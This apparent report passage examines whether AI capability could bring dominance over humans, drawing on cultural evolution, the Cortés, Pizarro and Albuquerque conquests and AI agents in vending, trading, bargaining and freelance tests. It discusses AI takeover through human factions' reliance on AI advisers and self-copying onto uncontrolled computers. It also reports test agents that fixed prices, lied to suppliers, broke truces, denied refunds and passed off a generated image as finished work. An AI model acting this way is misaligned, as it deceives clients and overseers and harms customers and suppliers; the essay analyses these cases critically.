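Both sides accept part of the other's case. Pinker, Tooby and Cosmides think that people learn from one another. Boyd and colleagues think the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds, but they deny that this is enough to explain human success. In *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort*, Derex and Boyd (2018) attribute the dominance of humans to both reasoning and cumulative culture.

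Culture needs certain mental abilities to get started. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* describes a model in which agents with very little ability produce nothing worth copying, while agents with a great deal hardly need to copy. The abilities that matter may not be the ones we would first call intelligence. When an adult opens a puzzle box using some pointless steps, children copy every step, while chimpanzees skip the pointless ones and get the reward more efficiently. But copying every step preserves techniques that nobody understands. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, which contains cyanide that cooks remove by long soaking and toasting. The amount that causes lasting harm is too small to taste, so a cook who skipped these tedious steps would notice nothing wrong.

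Intelligence and culture therefore multiply each other's effects. Alice has the ability to use human knowledge but hasn't inherited it, while a chimpanzee in Bob's kitchen is surrounded by that knowledge and can't use it. It makes little sense to divide human power into a share due to each, but the two explanations still lead to different expectations about AI. If individual intelligence explains human dominance, a being somewhat cleverer than a human should dominate in turn. If humans instead crossed a threshold beyond which knowledge accumulates, more intelligence need not bring another jump of the same kind. The rapid growth since 1850 and the enormous differences in power between societies of equally intelligent people both favour the threshold account. To repeat the human rise, AI systems would need a way to accumulate and use knowledge much faster than people do.

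### AI systems and the human stock of knowledge

Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, so the models begin with much of the knowledge that Bob inherited. An AI system with human-level intelligence but no access to human knowledge would be in Alice's position and would achieve very little. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, AI systems beat experts at designing experiments by tuning and combining known methods, much as people improved bows and kayaks.

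Software also has advantages that no human group has had. A copy of an AI system is exact, so $L$ in Henrich's model is zero, and an epidemic can't erase a skill as long as someone keeps the files. If one system learns something useful, its developer may be able to give every other copy that knowledge. But identical systems tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore far fewer ideas than a thousand different people. Systems that learned mostly from one another's output would also resemble the copiers who copy copiers, unless enough of them kept testing ideas against the world.

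Much human knowledge isn't written down. Grace notes that people also learn by picking up habits and customs, working alongside others, and inheriting equipment. A factory's owner benefits from the knowledge of the people who built it, even if neither the owner nor anyone on the internet could explain it all. The Polar Inuit knew what a kayak was but could not make one. An AI system that has read every published paper on chip manufacture may likewise be unable to make chips until it has worked with the machines. Grace expects that AI systems could learn from these sources too, if people give them the same opportunities as humans.

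Even with full access, a single very clever system would not have a civilisation of its own. Grace argues that a person twice as clever as anyone else gets a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good. An AI system in the same position would probably sell its work, as a household does, rather than try to build a rival body of knowledge. Most of its discoveries would then become shared knowledge that people could use. This differs greatly from the species comparison, since rhinos could never learn anything from the people who hunted them. The difference would shrink if the owners of AI systems kept the discoveries secret, or if the systems could use new knowledge long before people could.

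Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily outdo humans at extracting what they need from the shared stock of knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If so, they are probably better placed to compete with humanity than a comparison of individual intelligence would suggest, and the mistake about why humans dominate may make little difference to the outcome. The guess is about many AI systems working together, with access to laboratories, factories and colleagues as well as text. So far, people decide how much of that access AI systems get.

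## Conquest and industrialisation as cases of unequal capability

Human societies that met invaders with better tools and knowledge are a closer guide than rhinos to a contest between people and AI systems, because they could copy the invaders' weapons and ally with some invaders against others. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo draws on three such meetings from the early 1500s: the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, and the Portuguese seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean. In each, a small force beat far larger powers, although it began with a tiny fraction of their resources, knew little about them and quarrelled internally. Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' technology and cunning were only a little better than their opponents', so a small AI might take over the world without godlike powers.

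If this is right, capability can overcome a lack of resources much faster than it does in the market model. The conquest of the Aztec capital, for example, took a little over two years.

### Cortés in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, about a dozen horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had perhaps 5 million people, according to EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had between 200,000 and 300,000. Cortés fought the independent state of Tlaxcala, allied with it, and reached the capital in November. The next spring the governor of Cuba, who had not authorised the expedition, sent a larger force to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his army. But the people of Tenochtitlan rose up and drove the Spaniards out on 30 June 1520, killing several hundred of them and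 at least a thousand Tlaxcalans.

In May 1521 Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan again. By Kokotajlo's figures, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The city fell in August. EBSCO puts the allied force at only 25,000 to 50,000, but on either estimate local people made up at least 98 per cent of the attacking army. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, and the discussion after it, Kokotajlo accepted the 98 per cent figure and described the conquered empires as four orders of magnitude bigger than the invading forces. That ratio compares 500 soldiers with a whole population, whereas the armies at Tenochtitlan were of broadly similar size.

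Historians now mostly reject the question of how a few Spaniards beat an empire. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent books and calls the question misleading because it adopts the conquerors' version of events. Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that local people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. He has since criticised his own phrase "native allies", because it was often local leaders who recruited the Spaniards.

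The Tlaxcalans had resisted the Aztecs for decades and had their own reasons for fighting. Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, explains that they expected a victor to rule as the Aztecs did, by taxing its subjects and otherwise leaving them alone. Spain, however, was building an empire of direct control. Although indigenous allies did nearly all the fighting, the Spaniards ended up with most of the control over the region. They broke treaties with their allies other than Tlaxcala, which kept partial autonomy for the rest of the century.

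In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), Camilla Townsend argues that Cortés's allies stayed with him long enough for that to happen mostly because of Spanish technology, including ships and navigation as well as weapons. Steel armour and horses let a couple of hundred Spaniards hold off much larger forces on open ground, and Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before Tlaxcala asked for peace. Its leaders also understood that more ships could come. Kokotajlo thinks accounts like Townsend's can overstate the importance of steel armour, since many Spaniards swapped theirs for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

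### The part played by disease

Smallpox came too late to explain how Cortés first reached Tenochtitlan. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) traces the epidemic to the force that came to arrest him. It spread inland over the summer of 1520 and reached the capital in September or October, months after the Spaniards had fled. There it killed many experienced soldiers and commanders, as well as Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, after he had reigned for eighty days. It also killed leaders allied with Cortés, including Maxixcatzin, who had persuaded the Tlaxcalans to stand by him after the retreat.

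Estimates of the death toll vary widely. One historian whom McCaa criticises thought the outbreak no worse than those in Europe, while some early texts claim that it killed half the population. McCaa prefers a figure below half but several times the European rate. In *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002) put the deaths at 5 to 8 million, which is at least EBSCO's figure for the population of the whole empire. They attribute a further 7 to 17 million deaths to epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576, perhaps of a native fever carried by rodents. These later deaths came decades after the conquest, so they can't explain why Tenochtitlan fell, but their scale helps to explain why Mexico's people could not throw the Spaniards out later.

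Readers pressed Kokotajlo on disease, and the essay briefly carried a caveat limiting its conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. Kokotajlo withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories, but it seems closer to the truth for Mexico. In the essay's discussion, Kokotajlo points out that smallpox struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that the final assault still met fierce resistance from a huge army. Both points are fair, and even a tenfold fall in population would have left the Spaniards far outnumbered on their own. But smallpox also weakened the leadership of the resistance. Just before the decisive campaign, it killed the man who had organised that resistance, and his young successor had no time to secure the loyalty of subject towns, which Cortés then won over one by one.

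### Pizarro in Peru

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war over the throne. Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a peaceful meeting, ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. He gave orders through Atahualpa for months, then executed him in 1533. With the help of Atahualpa's local opponents, the Spaniards took the capital, Cuzco, and installed a puppet ruler, Manco Inca. Manco later rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the city. Inca resistance lasted until 1572, forty years after the ambush.

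Disease may have weakened the Inca empire before Pizarro arrived. According to CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA*, an illness killed the emperor Huayna Capac in 1527 and then his eldest son, and the struggle over the succession became the civil war. Some historians think the illness was smallpox, which could have spread overland from earlier Spanish expeditions, but the evidence is inconclusive. In 2026 researchers reported smallpox DNA of European origin from two people buried in northern Chile. According to Archaeology's *Smallpox Virus Detected in Inca Remains Came From Europe* (2026), the remains date from between 1492 and 1631, a range too wide to show whether the virus arrived before Pizarro did.

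Kokotajlo doesn't think technology alone explains these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they knew the country far better than the Spaniards did. He guesses that they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic skill. The Spaniards had practised on the Canary Islands and in the Caribbean, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés's example, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with invaders from another continent.

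But much of the evidence for this skill comes from the conquerors. Cortés told his king that he had arrested the Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, a week after reaching Tenochtitlan, and had then ruled the empire through him for over five months. Townsend doubts it. Cortés didn't try to tell anyone at the time, other Spaniards described Moctezuma as carrying on much as before, and in the earliest known local record the arrest comes after the rival Spanish force had landed. Cortés also had a legal motive to claim an early arrest, because the king could annex only lands that submitted willingly or that he took in a just war. If Moctezuma had already submitted, the uprising was treason and the war was just. The arrest may have been a desperate act by a guest about to lose everything, rather than a brilliant stroke by 500 men, and may have happened several months later than Cortés claimed.

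### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

The Portuguese case matters most to Kokotajlo's argument because Afonso de Albuquerque had no epidemic to help him and did not face an empire in civil war. His opponents had gunpowder and, in several battles, more cannon than he did. In 1506 he helped the Portuguese king plan to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade, and he usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers to carry out the plan. He took Goa, on the west coast of India, in early 1510, lost it to the Sultan of Bijapur's army within months, and recaptured it that November with help from a local privateer, Timoji. Malacca, which commanded the strait between the Indian Ocean and China, fell in August 1511. Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, submitted for good in 1515.

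Albuquerque had not completed the plan by 1513, contrary to Kokotajlo's account. He failed that year to take Aden, the port he needed to close the Red Sea, and the old trade route stayed open. By the 1560s Venetian merchants were again buying about as much pepper in Egypt as they had before the Portuguese came.

The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority in Asia at this time. The Portuguese succeeded largely because the great land empires cared little about the sea, and because Europeans on land deferred to local rulers. Albuquerque is therefore a different kind of precedent from Cortés, since he shows that a small force with better ships and forts can take valuable points in a network without plague or civil war among its enemies. He could not have conquered India. Local allies and rivalries between states,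 which the historians stress in Mexico and Peru, were also present here, and Kokotajlo calls the allies crucial.

### Failed conquests

We can learn little from three successes unless we know how many attempts failed. Kokotajlo denies choosing the cases for their outcome. After considering Cortés and Pizarro, Kokotajlo predicted that the same region and period had produced a similar conqueror, then searched and found Albuquerque. Kokotajlo also denies that the conquistadors had many failures and only a few successes.

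Restall disagrees, in a passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012). He writes that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones, and cites early attempts on Yucatan and a journey into Amazonia. He attributes most of the Spanish success to disease, local disunity and steel swords, and thinks an expedition like Cortés's would very probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. When asked about failures after the talk, Kokotajlo said that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and starved, and that Cortés and Pizarro nearly starved too.

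One of the failures is especially informative because its leader had the same equipment and experience as the winners. Pedro de Alvarado, formerly one of Cortés's captains, sailed from Guatemala in 1534 to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. He led his Spaniards and many enslaved and conscripted local people over a snowbound pass in the Andes, where many died of cold. The survivors found that a rival Spaniard had already founded a settlement at Quito, and Alvarado went home.

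Townsend nevertheless considers the conquest of Mexico inevitable, since if Cortés had failed, another expedition would soon have followed. This is compatible with Restall's view. Suppose an expedition must survive six crises and has a 70 per cent chance of surviving each. Only about one in eight expeditions will succeed, but if ten try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 70 per cent. This calculation assumes that the defenders don't learn from earlier attempts. By the same reasoning, a weak attacker who can try repeatedly may be more dangerous than a strong one who can try only once.

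Other peoples held Europeans off for centuries. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no emperor for the Spaniards to capture, learned to fight on horseback and remained largely independent until the 1880s. Ming China's fleet defeated the Portuguese near Guangzhou in 1521 and 1522, within a year of the fall of Tenochtitlan.

In tropical Africa, disease protected the defenders, whose states also had large armies and bought guns from European traders. The Portuguese had built forts on the coast in the fifteenth century, but Europeans controlled little of the interior before the later nineteenth century. Philip Curtin found in *Death by Migration* (1989) that British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone between 1817 and 1836 died at a rate of 483 per thousand each year. When Britain sent steamers up the River Niger in 1841, about a third of the Europeans on board died. The members of another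 expedition in 1854 took daily doses of quinine, a drug against malaria, and none of them died.

| Case | Invaders' advantage in equipment | Disease | Local allies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–21 | Steel, horses, ships | Hit defenders and allies from 1520 | Nearly the whole army | Empire fell |
| Peru, 1532–72 | Steel, horses | May have hit defenders before 1532 | Important, after a civil war | Empire fell |
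| Indian Ocean ports, 1507–15 | Ships, some guns | No important role | Important | Key ports taken, except Aden |
| African interior before 1850 | Modest on land | Hit the invaders | In some places | Few lasting conquests |

### Industrialisation and catching up

In the nineteenth century the gap in equipment became far wider than it had been in the time of Cortés or Albuquerque. The economist Angus Maddison estimated in *Contours of the World Economy* (2007) that Britain's output per person, in dollars of 1990 purchasing power, rose from about $1,700 in 1820 to $4,900 in 1913, while China's fell from $600 to $550. The ratio between them grew from just under three to nearly nine, although Britain's annual growth was only about 1.2 percentage points higher than China's. Figures this old are rough, and Stephen Broadberry and colleagues later dated the start of the gap to around 1700.

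European military reach grew with industrialisation. Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981) reports that Europeans occupied or controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800, counting former colonies, and 84 per cent by 1914. Steamers, quinine and rapid-firing guns let Europeans hold regions that earlier invaders could not, including most of Africa.

Greater total wealth did not protect the societies that fell behind. By Maddison's estimates, China's economy was about six times as large as Britain's in 1820, yet Britain won the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, partly because it could send iron steamers up Chinese rivers to fight. Britain's large technological lead let it force a distant country to cede Hong Kong and open five ports, but did not enable it to govern China.

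The losers could also copy the winners' methods. Japan began to rebuild its state and army on Western lines after 1868, and by 1905 it had defeated Russia. Its output per person rose only from 23 per cent of Britain's in 1870 to 28 per cent in 1913, and did not reach Britain's level until about 1980. Weapons and military organisation therefore spread much faster than general prosperity. Ethiopia did not industrialise, but it imported enough modern rifles to defeat an Italian invasion in 1896. In China, income per person rose from about 6 per cent of the British level in 1950 to more than a fifth in 2003.

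Copying takes time and usually requires independence. Japan had nearly forty years free of foreign rule. The Incas were copying too, but they had already lost their emperor and their capital. Dyck cites examples of them capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

The sides in these cases differed in technology, organisation, practice in dealing with strangers, information and immunity to disease, which were mostly products of cumulative culture and geography. None of the cases measures differences in innate intelligence between individuals. Townsend, following the biologist Jared Diamond, traces the gap between Spain and Mexico to the wild plants native to each region. Eurasia had protein-rich crops that rewarded early full-time farming, while Mexican farmers needed thousands of years to turn a nearly useless grass into maize.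 The British could conquer the African interior by 1900 but not in 1800, although their innate intelligence had hardly changed.

These cases support the claim that capability, in a broad sense, can outweigh greater resources, but they do not test whether intelligence can supply that capability. Kokotajlo recognises this gap and guesses that an AI's intelligence might give it the same benefits as the conquistadors' experience. It might, particularly if the AI had read the accounts of past conquests, but the Spaniards gained much of their experience by trying things and surviving. An AI would get less of that practice if people noticed its early attempts.

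The historians' emphasis on local allies undermines the picture of a few brilliant invaders, but it strengthens Kokotajlo's argument in one respect. In the later talk, Kokotajlo describes takeover as a diplomatic process in which a small party wins a fight, gains followers and uses them in the next fight, so it never needs more strength than the rest of the world combined. If local people did 98 per cent of the fighting, the Spaniards needed even less strength of their own than the traditional story suggests. Kokotajlo imagines an AI version in which human factions with AI advisers defeat factions without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

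That route requires people to keep cooperating with a party that will later dominate them. The Tlaxcalans could hardly have known what Spaniards had done in the Caribbean, whereas anyone who now deals with an AI system can read about Tlaxcala and about AI risk. People who know the danger may still cooperate if each faction fears its rivals more than the AI system advising it, much as the Tlaxcalans found the Spaniards useful against their old enemy, the Aztecs.

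AI systems and conquerors also depend on others in different ways. The Spaniards in Tenochtitlan relied on their hosts for food, and when the residents stopped supplying it, the horses ate the straw mats off the floors. But the Spaniards could fight their way out and get food from Tlaxcala. An AI system needs chips and power supplies that people operate, so it would need either human allies to keep them running or copies on machines its opponents don't control. If it could find the computers, copying itself would be far easier than bringing reinforcements across the Atlantic was for Cortés.

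Kokotajlo describes the essay as the work of a non-historian and says that one set of cases proves nothing about AI. Mexico and Peru are hard to dismiss as evidence that a small party can sometimes gain control of a much larger society without overwhelming superiority. We can't infer from them how often to expect this, because nobody has a full count of the attempts and the results depended heavily on what was happening among the defenders. The speed of any change in capability also matters. Japan had decades to copy industrial technology, while the Aztecs had about two years between Cortés's landing and the fall of their capital.

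## What AI agents earn in markets, bargaining and paid work

Since early 2025, researchers have given AI agents shops to run, money to trade with, goods to haggle over and freelance projects to complete, and compared what different models earned. These are the most direct tests of whether greater capability brings more resources, because the evidence from conquistadors and Swedish taxpayers applies to AI only by analogy. Most of the tests are small or simulated, and AI companies run many of them.

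### Simulated vending machines

The best-known business test is Vending-Bench 2, from the start-up Andon Labs. An AI agent starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for a simulated year. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes obstacles such as adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, so an agent has to stay on track for a long time as well as choose good prices.

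Early agents often failed to do that. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, introduced the original version of the test and reported that the best model averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong. One agent misread its delivery schedule, decided the business had failed, and tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

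Later models earned much more on the second version. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives final balances of $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in early 2026. By July, Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182.

Newer models did not always earn more, though. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a newer model behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. Claude Fable 5 also underperformed in June, according to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence, although it completed nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8 in another test. A newer model can therefore be much better at one way of earning money without being better at others.

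Andon Labs calculates that a good strategy would make about $206 a day for most of the year, or roughly $63,000, so Opus 5 finished with less than a fifth of what may be possible. Nobody has shown that a person could earn that much. The calculation also assumes the same profit every day, because one machine can sell only so much. A better agent earns more but can't use the money to open a second machine, so the test measures a difference in the level of resources but provides little evidence about how fast a lead would compound.

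### Competition between the agents

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. They know their rivals are AI systems but not which models. In the July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, third with about $3,200. The model that had scored highest when working alone did not win against strong rivals, and it ended with over a third less money than it had made on its own.

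Some agents tried to win by reducing competition. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 persuaded three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

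It is less clear that such tactics explain who wins. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its Arena runs, against two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also paid only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds came to about $109 a run, or 1.5 per cent of its final balance, so refusing refunds saved Opus 5 very little.

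An earlier result supports the same conclusion, though the evidence is weaker. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company's model won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in the comparison, but he was citing Andon Labs' results. Opus 4.8's lower earnings may not be due to its honesty either, since Anthropic found that the model coped poorly with adversarial agents.

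### Real shops

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's employees tried harder to cheat it than simulated customers do. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, which had made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products. It lost money mostly by being too obliging. Staff talked it into discounts and asked for cubes of tungsten metal, which it sold at a loss. It also missed easy profits. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind.

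The second phase went better. Anthropic used newer models, opened machines in New York and London, and reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But it kept changing the set-up during the trial, for example by giving Claudius customer-relationship software, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* notes that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained serious obstacles.

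This trial is the best evidence that vulnerability to other people can cancel out an agent's other abilities. A shopkeeper who finds good suppliers and prices most things sensibly can still lose everything to a few persistent customers. However, these customers were unusual because they worked at an AI company, enjoyed testing the system, and were not trying to make a living from its mistakes.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI and related companies. The agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and can pay Andon Labs to do physical work such as restocking. In 2026 Andon Labs also tested agents as managers of physical shops. Distill Intelligence reports that one agent, Mona, made 44,000 Swedish kronor (over $4,000) in sales and lost money on an event that it considered good publicity. The sales figure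 doesn't show whether the shop made a profit, and a vending machine or shop run as an experiment may attract customers who come mainly to see the AI.

### Trading

Of these activities, financial trading is closest to the market model. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each of real money for a contest called Alpha Arena. For about two and a half weeks the models traded cryptocurrency contracts that let them bet with borrowed money. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 per cent and DeepSeek's model about 5 per cent. The other four, from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, lost between about 30 and 63 per cent. Bitcoin ended the contest close to where it started, so holding it would have beaten four of the six models.

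The ranking is almost useless as a measure of trading skill. Qwen3 Max ranked first, about 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the six models. By the selection formula, the best of six equally skilled traders would on average finish about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean through luck alone. The heavy losses are more informative, because they show that most of the models took risks that could have ruined them within weeks.

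Tests with more models or longer periods also show little sign of an advantage. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), Haofei Yu and colleagues tested 21 language models for 50 days using live prices from the US stock market and a prediction market. Models that ranked higher on a popular leaderboard of chatbot quality did not reliably earn more. *StockBench* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated trading in leading US shares over four months of 2025 and found that most models struggled to beat buying and holding the shares.

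Many earlier papers reported large profits from AI trading strategies. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested such strategies on two decades of data and more than 100 shares and funds, and most of the advantage disappeared. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when they fell. Another weakness of tests on old data is that a language model may have read about what happened next.

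No test of a few weeks could detect a realistic edge. Suppose an agent beats the market by 5 percentage points a year on average, which would make it one of the world's best investors, and its result relative to the market typically varies by 10 points from year to year. After $T$ years its expected lead is $5T$ points and the usual effect of luck is $10\sqrt{T}$. The lead reaches twice the effect of luck only when

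$$5T = 2 \times 10\sqrt{T}, \quad\text{so}\quad T = 16 \text{ years}.$$

Developers replace their models every few months. An agent that made many independent bets a day would need far less time, because luck averages out faster, but none of these models traded that way.

These results all come from 2025 models. AI forecasters have improved a great deal since then, but not enough to reliably beat market prices on ForecastBench. Professional trading firms also compete to profit from the same pricing mistakes, with faster connections and private data. A firm whose AI system had a real edge would have good reason to keep it secret, so the public tests probably leave out the best performers.

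### Bargaining between stronger and weaker models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of an advantage. In this experiment, AI agents bought and sold employees' belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted to bargain. Each volunteer got $100 to spend, and their agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without asking them for approval.

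Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one run, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and participants did not learn which one until they had completed a survey. The agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

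Anthropic assigned the models at random and the same goods were for sale in each run, so it could compare prices for the same object. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are about 13 and 12 per cent of the average price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku, when the average was between five and six.

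The estimates are imprecise. The p-value for the seller's gain is 0.03, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 cents to $5. Anthropic also chose at random who got which model, but did not choose which deals took place. If Opus agents were better at finding eager buyers, part of their gain came from searching rather than haggling.

Even so, an edge of this size would matter greatly to someone who traded for a living. If two dealers bought and resold goods worth $20, the one with Haiku would buy and sell at $20 and make nothing. The one with Opus would buy at $17.55 and sell at $22.68, gaining 29 per cent on each round trip of buying and reselling. The logarithm of the ratio between their wealth would grow by about 0.26 per round trip, compared with Charlotte's 0.02 per bet. If the dealer with Opus started with a hundredth of the other's money, they could catch up in 18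 round trips.

Real dealers would soon run into limits that the calculation ignores. As the business grew, a dealer would run short of goods and of people willing to trade at unfavourable prices. The other dealer could also switch to Opus, and the advantage would disappear because it depends on trading against a weaker model. The experiment included only two models, so we can't tell whether more capable models would keep getting better prices or the gains would level off.

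Ordinary skill in instructing an agent did not make up for a weaker model. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on how many items sold or at what price, once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. Alex Imas, Sanjog Misra and a colleague found in 2025 that people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed, so this result may not hold elsewhere.

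The people with the weaker model mostly did not notice that they were losing. Haiku users rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average and Opus users at 4.05, on a scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 those of the Haiku run, a split that chance could easily produce. In the market model, David could protect himself by refusing to bet against Charlotte, but only if he knew he was losing.

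The participants were colleagues trading odds and ends, and one asked his agent above all to be nice. Nobody tried to trick an agent into revealing the lowest price its owner would accept. In a hostile market, a model that bargains well but is easy to trick might do worse than a simpler one that always sticks to a fixed price.

### Freelance projects

Most people get their resources by working for others, and an AI agent could do the same. The *Remote Labor Index*, built by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. On average, the projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours and were worth about $633, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the "automation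 rate" is the share of projects on which they judge that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

*Remote Labor Index*, published in October 2025, reported that the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Fable 5. The best rate had risen more than sixfold in nine months, with no sign of levelling off.

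Better models account for only part of this. The researchers also gave the newer agents more generous conditions, with up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until the first one improved them. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. Comparing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 is fairer than comparing either with the 2025 agents, because the two models had the same budget and similar tools.

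An agent with a high success rate can still lose money. Suppose Fable 5 took on every project, was paid only for accepted work, and succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects. It would earn about $100 per attempt, and each attempt could cost up to $150 in computing. It could do much better by choosing projects it was likely to complete, but agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. An AI judge was also too optimistic, accepting 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects when human evaluators accepted 6.25 per cent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had hidden the flaws of a crude 3D model by submitting a picture from an image generator as if it showed the finished design.

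Longer projects were not harder for the agents, although longer programming tasks usually are. The agents could produce some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they failed at tasks a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. An agent that could choose its work might therefore earn a lot from a narrow range of jobs long before it could replace most freelancers.

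The test leaves out much of what a freelancer does to get paid. It excludes projects that need direct client contact, physical work or a long wait to judge the results. The agents also did not have to win the commission or collect the fee, and nobody tried to cheat them. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on such tests to track real usefulness, but argue that even high scores would not imply that AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are so self-contained.

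### Creating value and taking it

Two agents can earn the same amount but affect everyone else very differently. When an agent designs a ring for less than a freelancer would charge, the client gains, although the freelancer may lose a commission. When Opus gets an extra $2.68 for someone's old bicycle, the buyer loses $2.68. Project Deal contains both kinds of gain, since the two extra deals per person presumably left both parties better off, unless they displaced deals that Haiku agents would have made. Beating the market in trading mostly transfers money from other traders, though accurate prices also have some value to everyone else.

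The vending tests also mix creating value with taking it from others. Keeping a machine stocked with things people want creates value. Opus 4.6 got a 40 per cent price cut by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from no one else, and that saving came out of the supplier's income. Price-fixing takes money from customers and prevents some worthwhile sales.

How an agent makes its money affects how far it could grow. People have little reason to resist an agent that makes them better off, so it can keep growing until it has met the demand for its work. An agent that profits by taking from others needs a continuing supply of victims, who can learn from their losses, leave or sue. Project Deal suggests that they may be slow to react if the losses are small and they never see what a better agent would have got them.

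### Why the real edge could be larger or smaller

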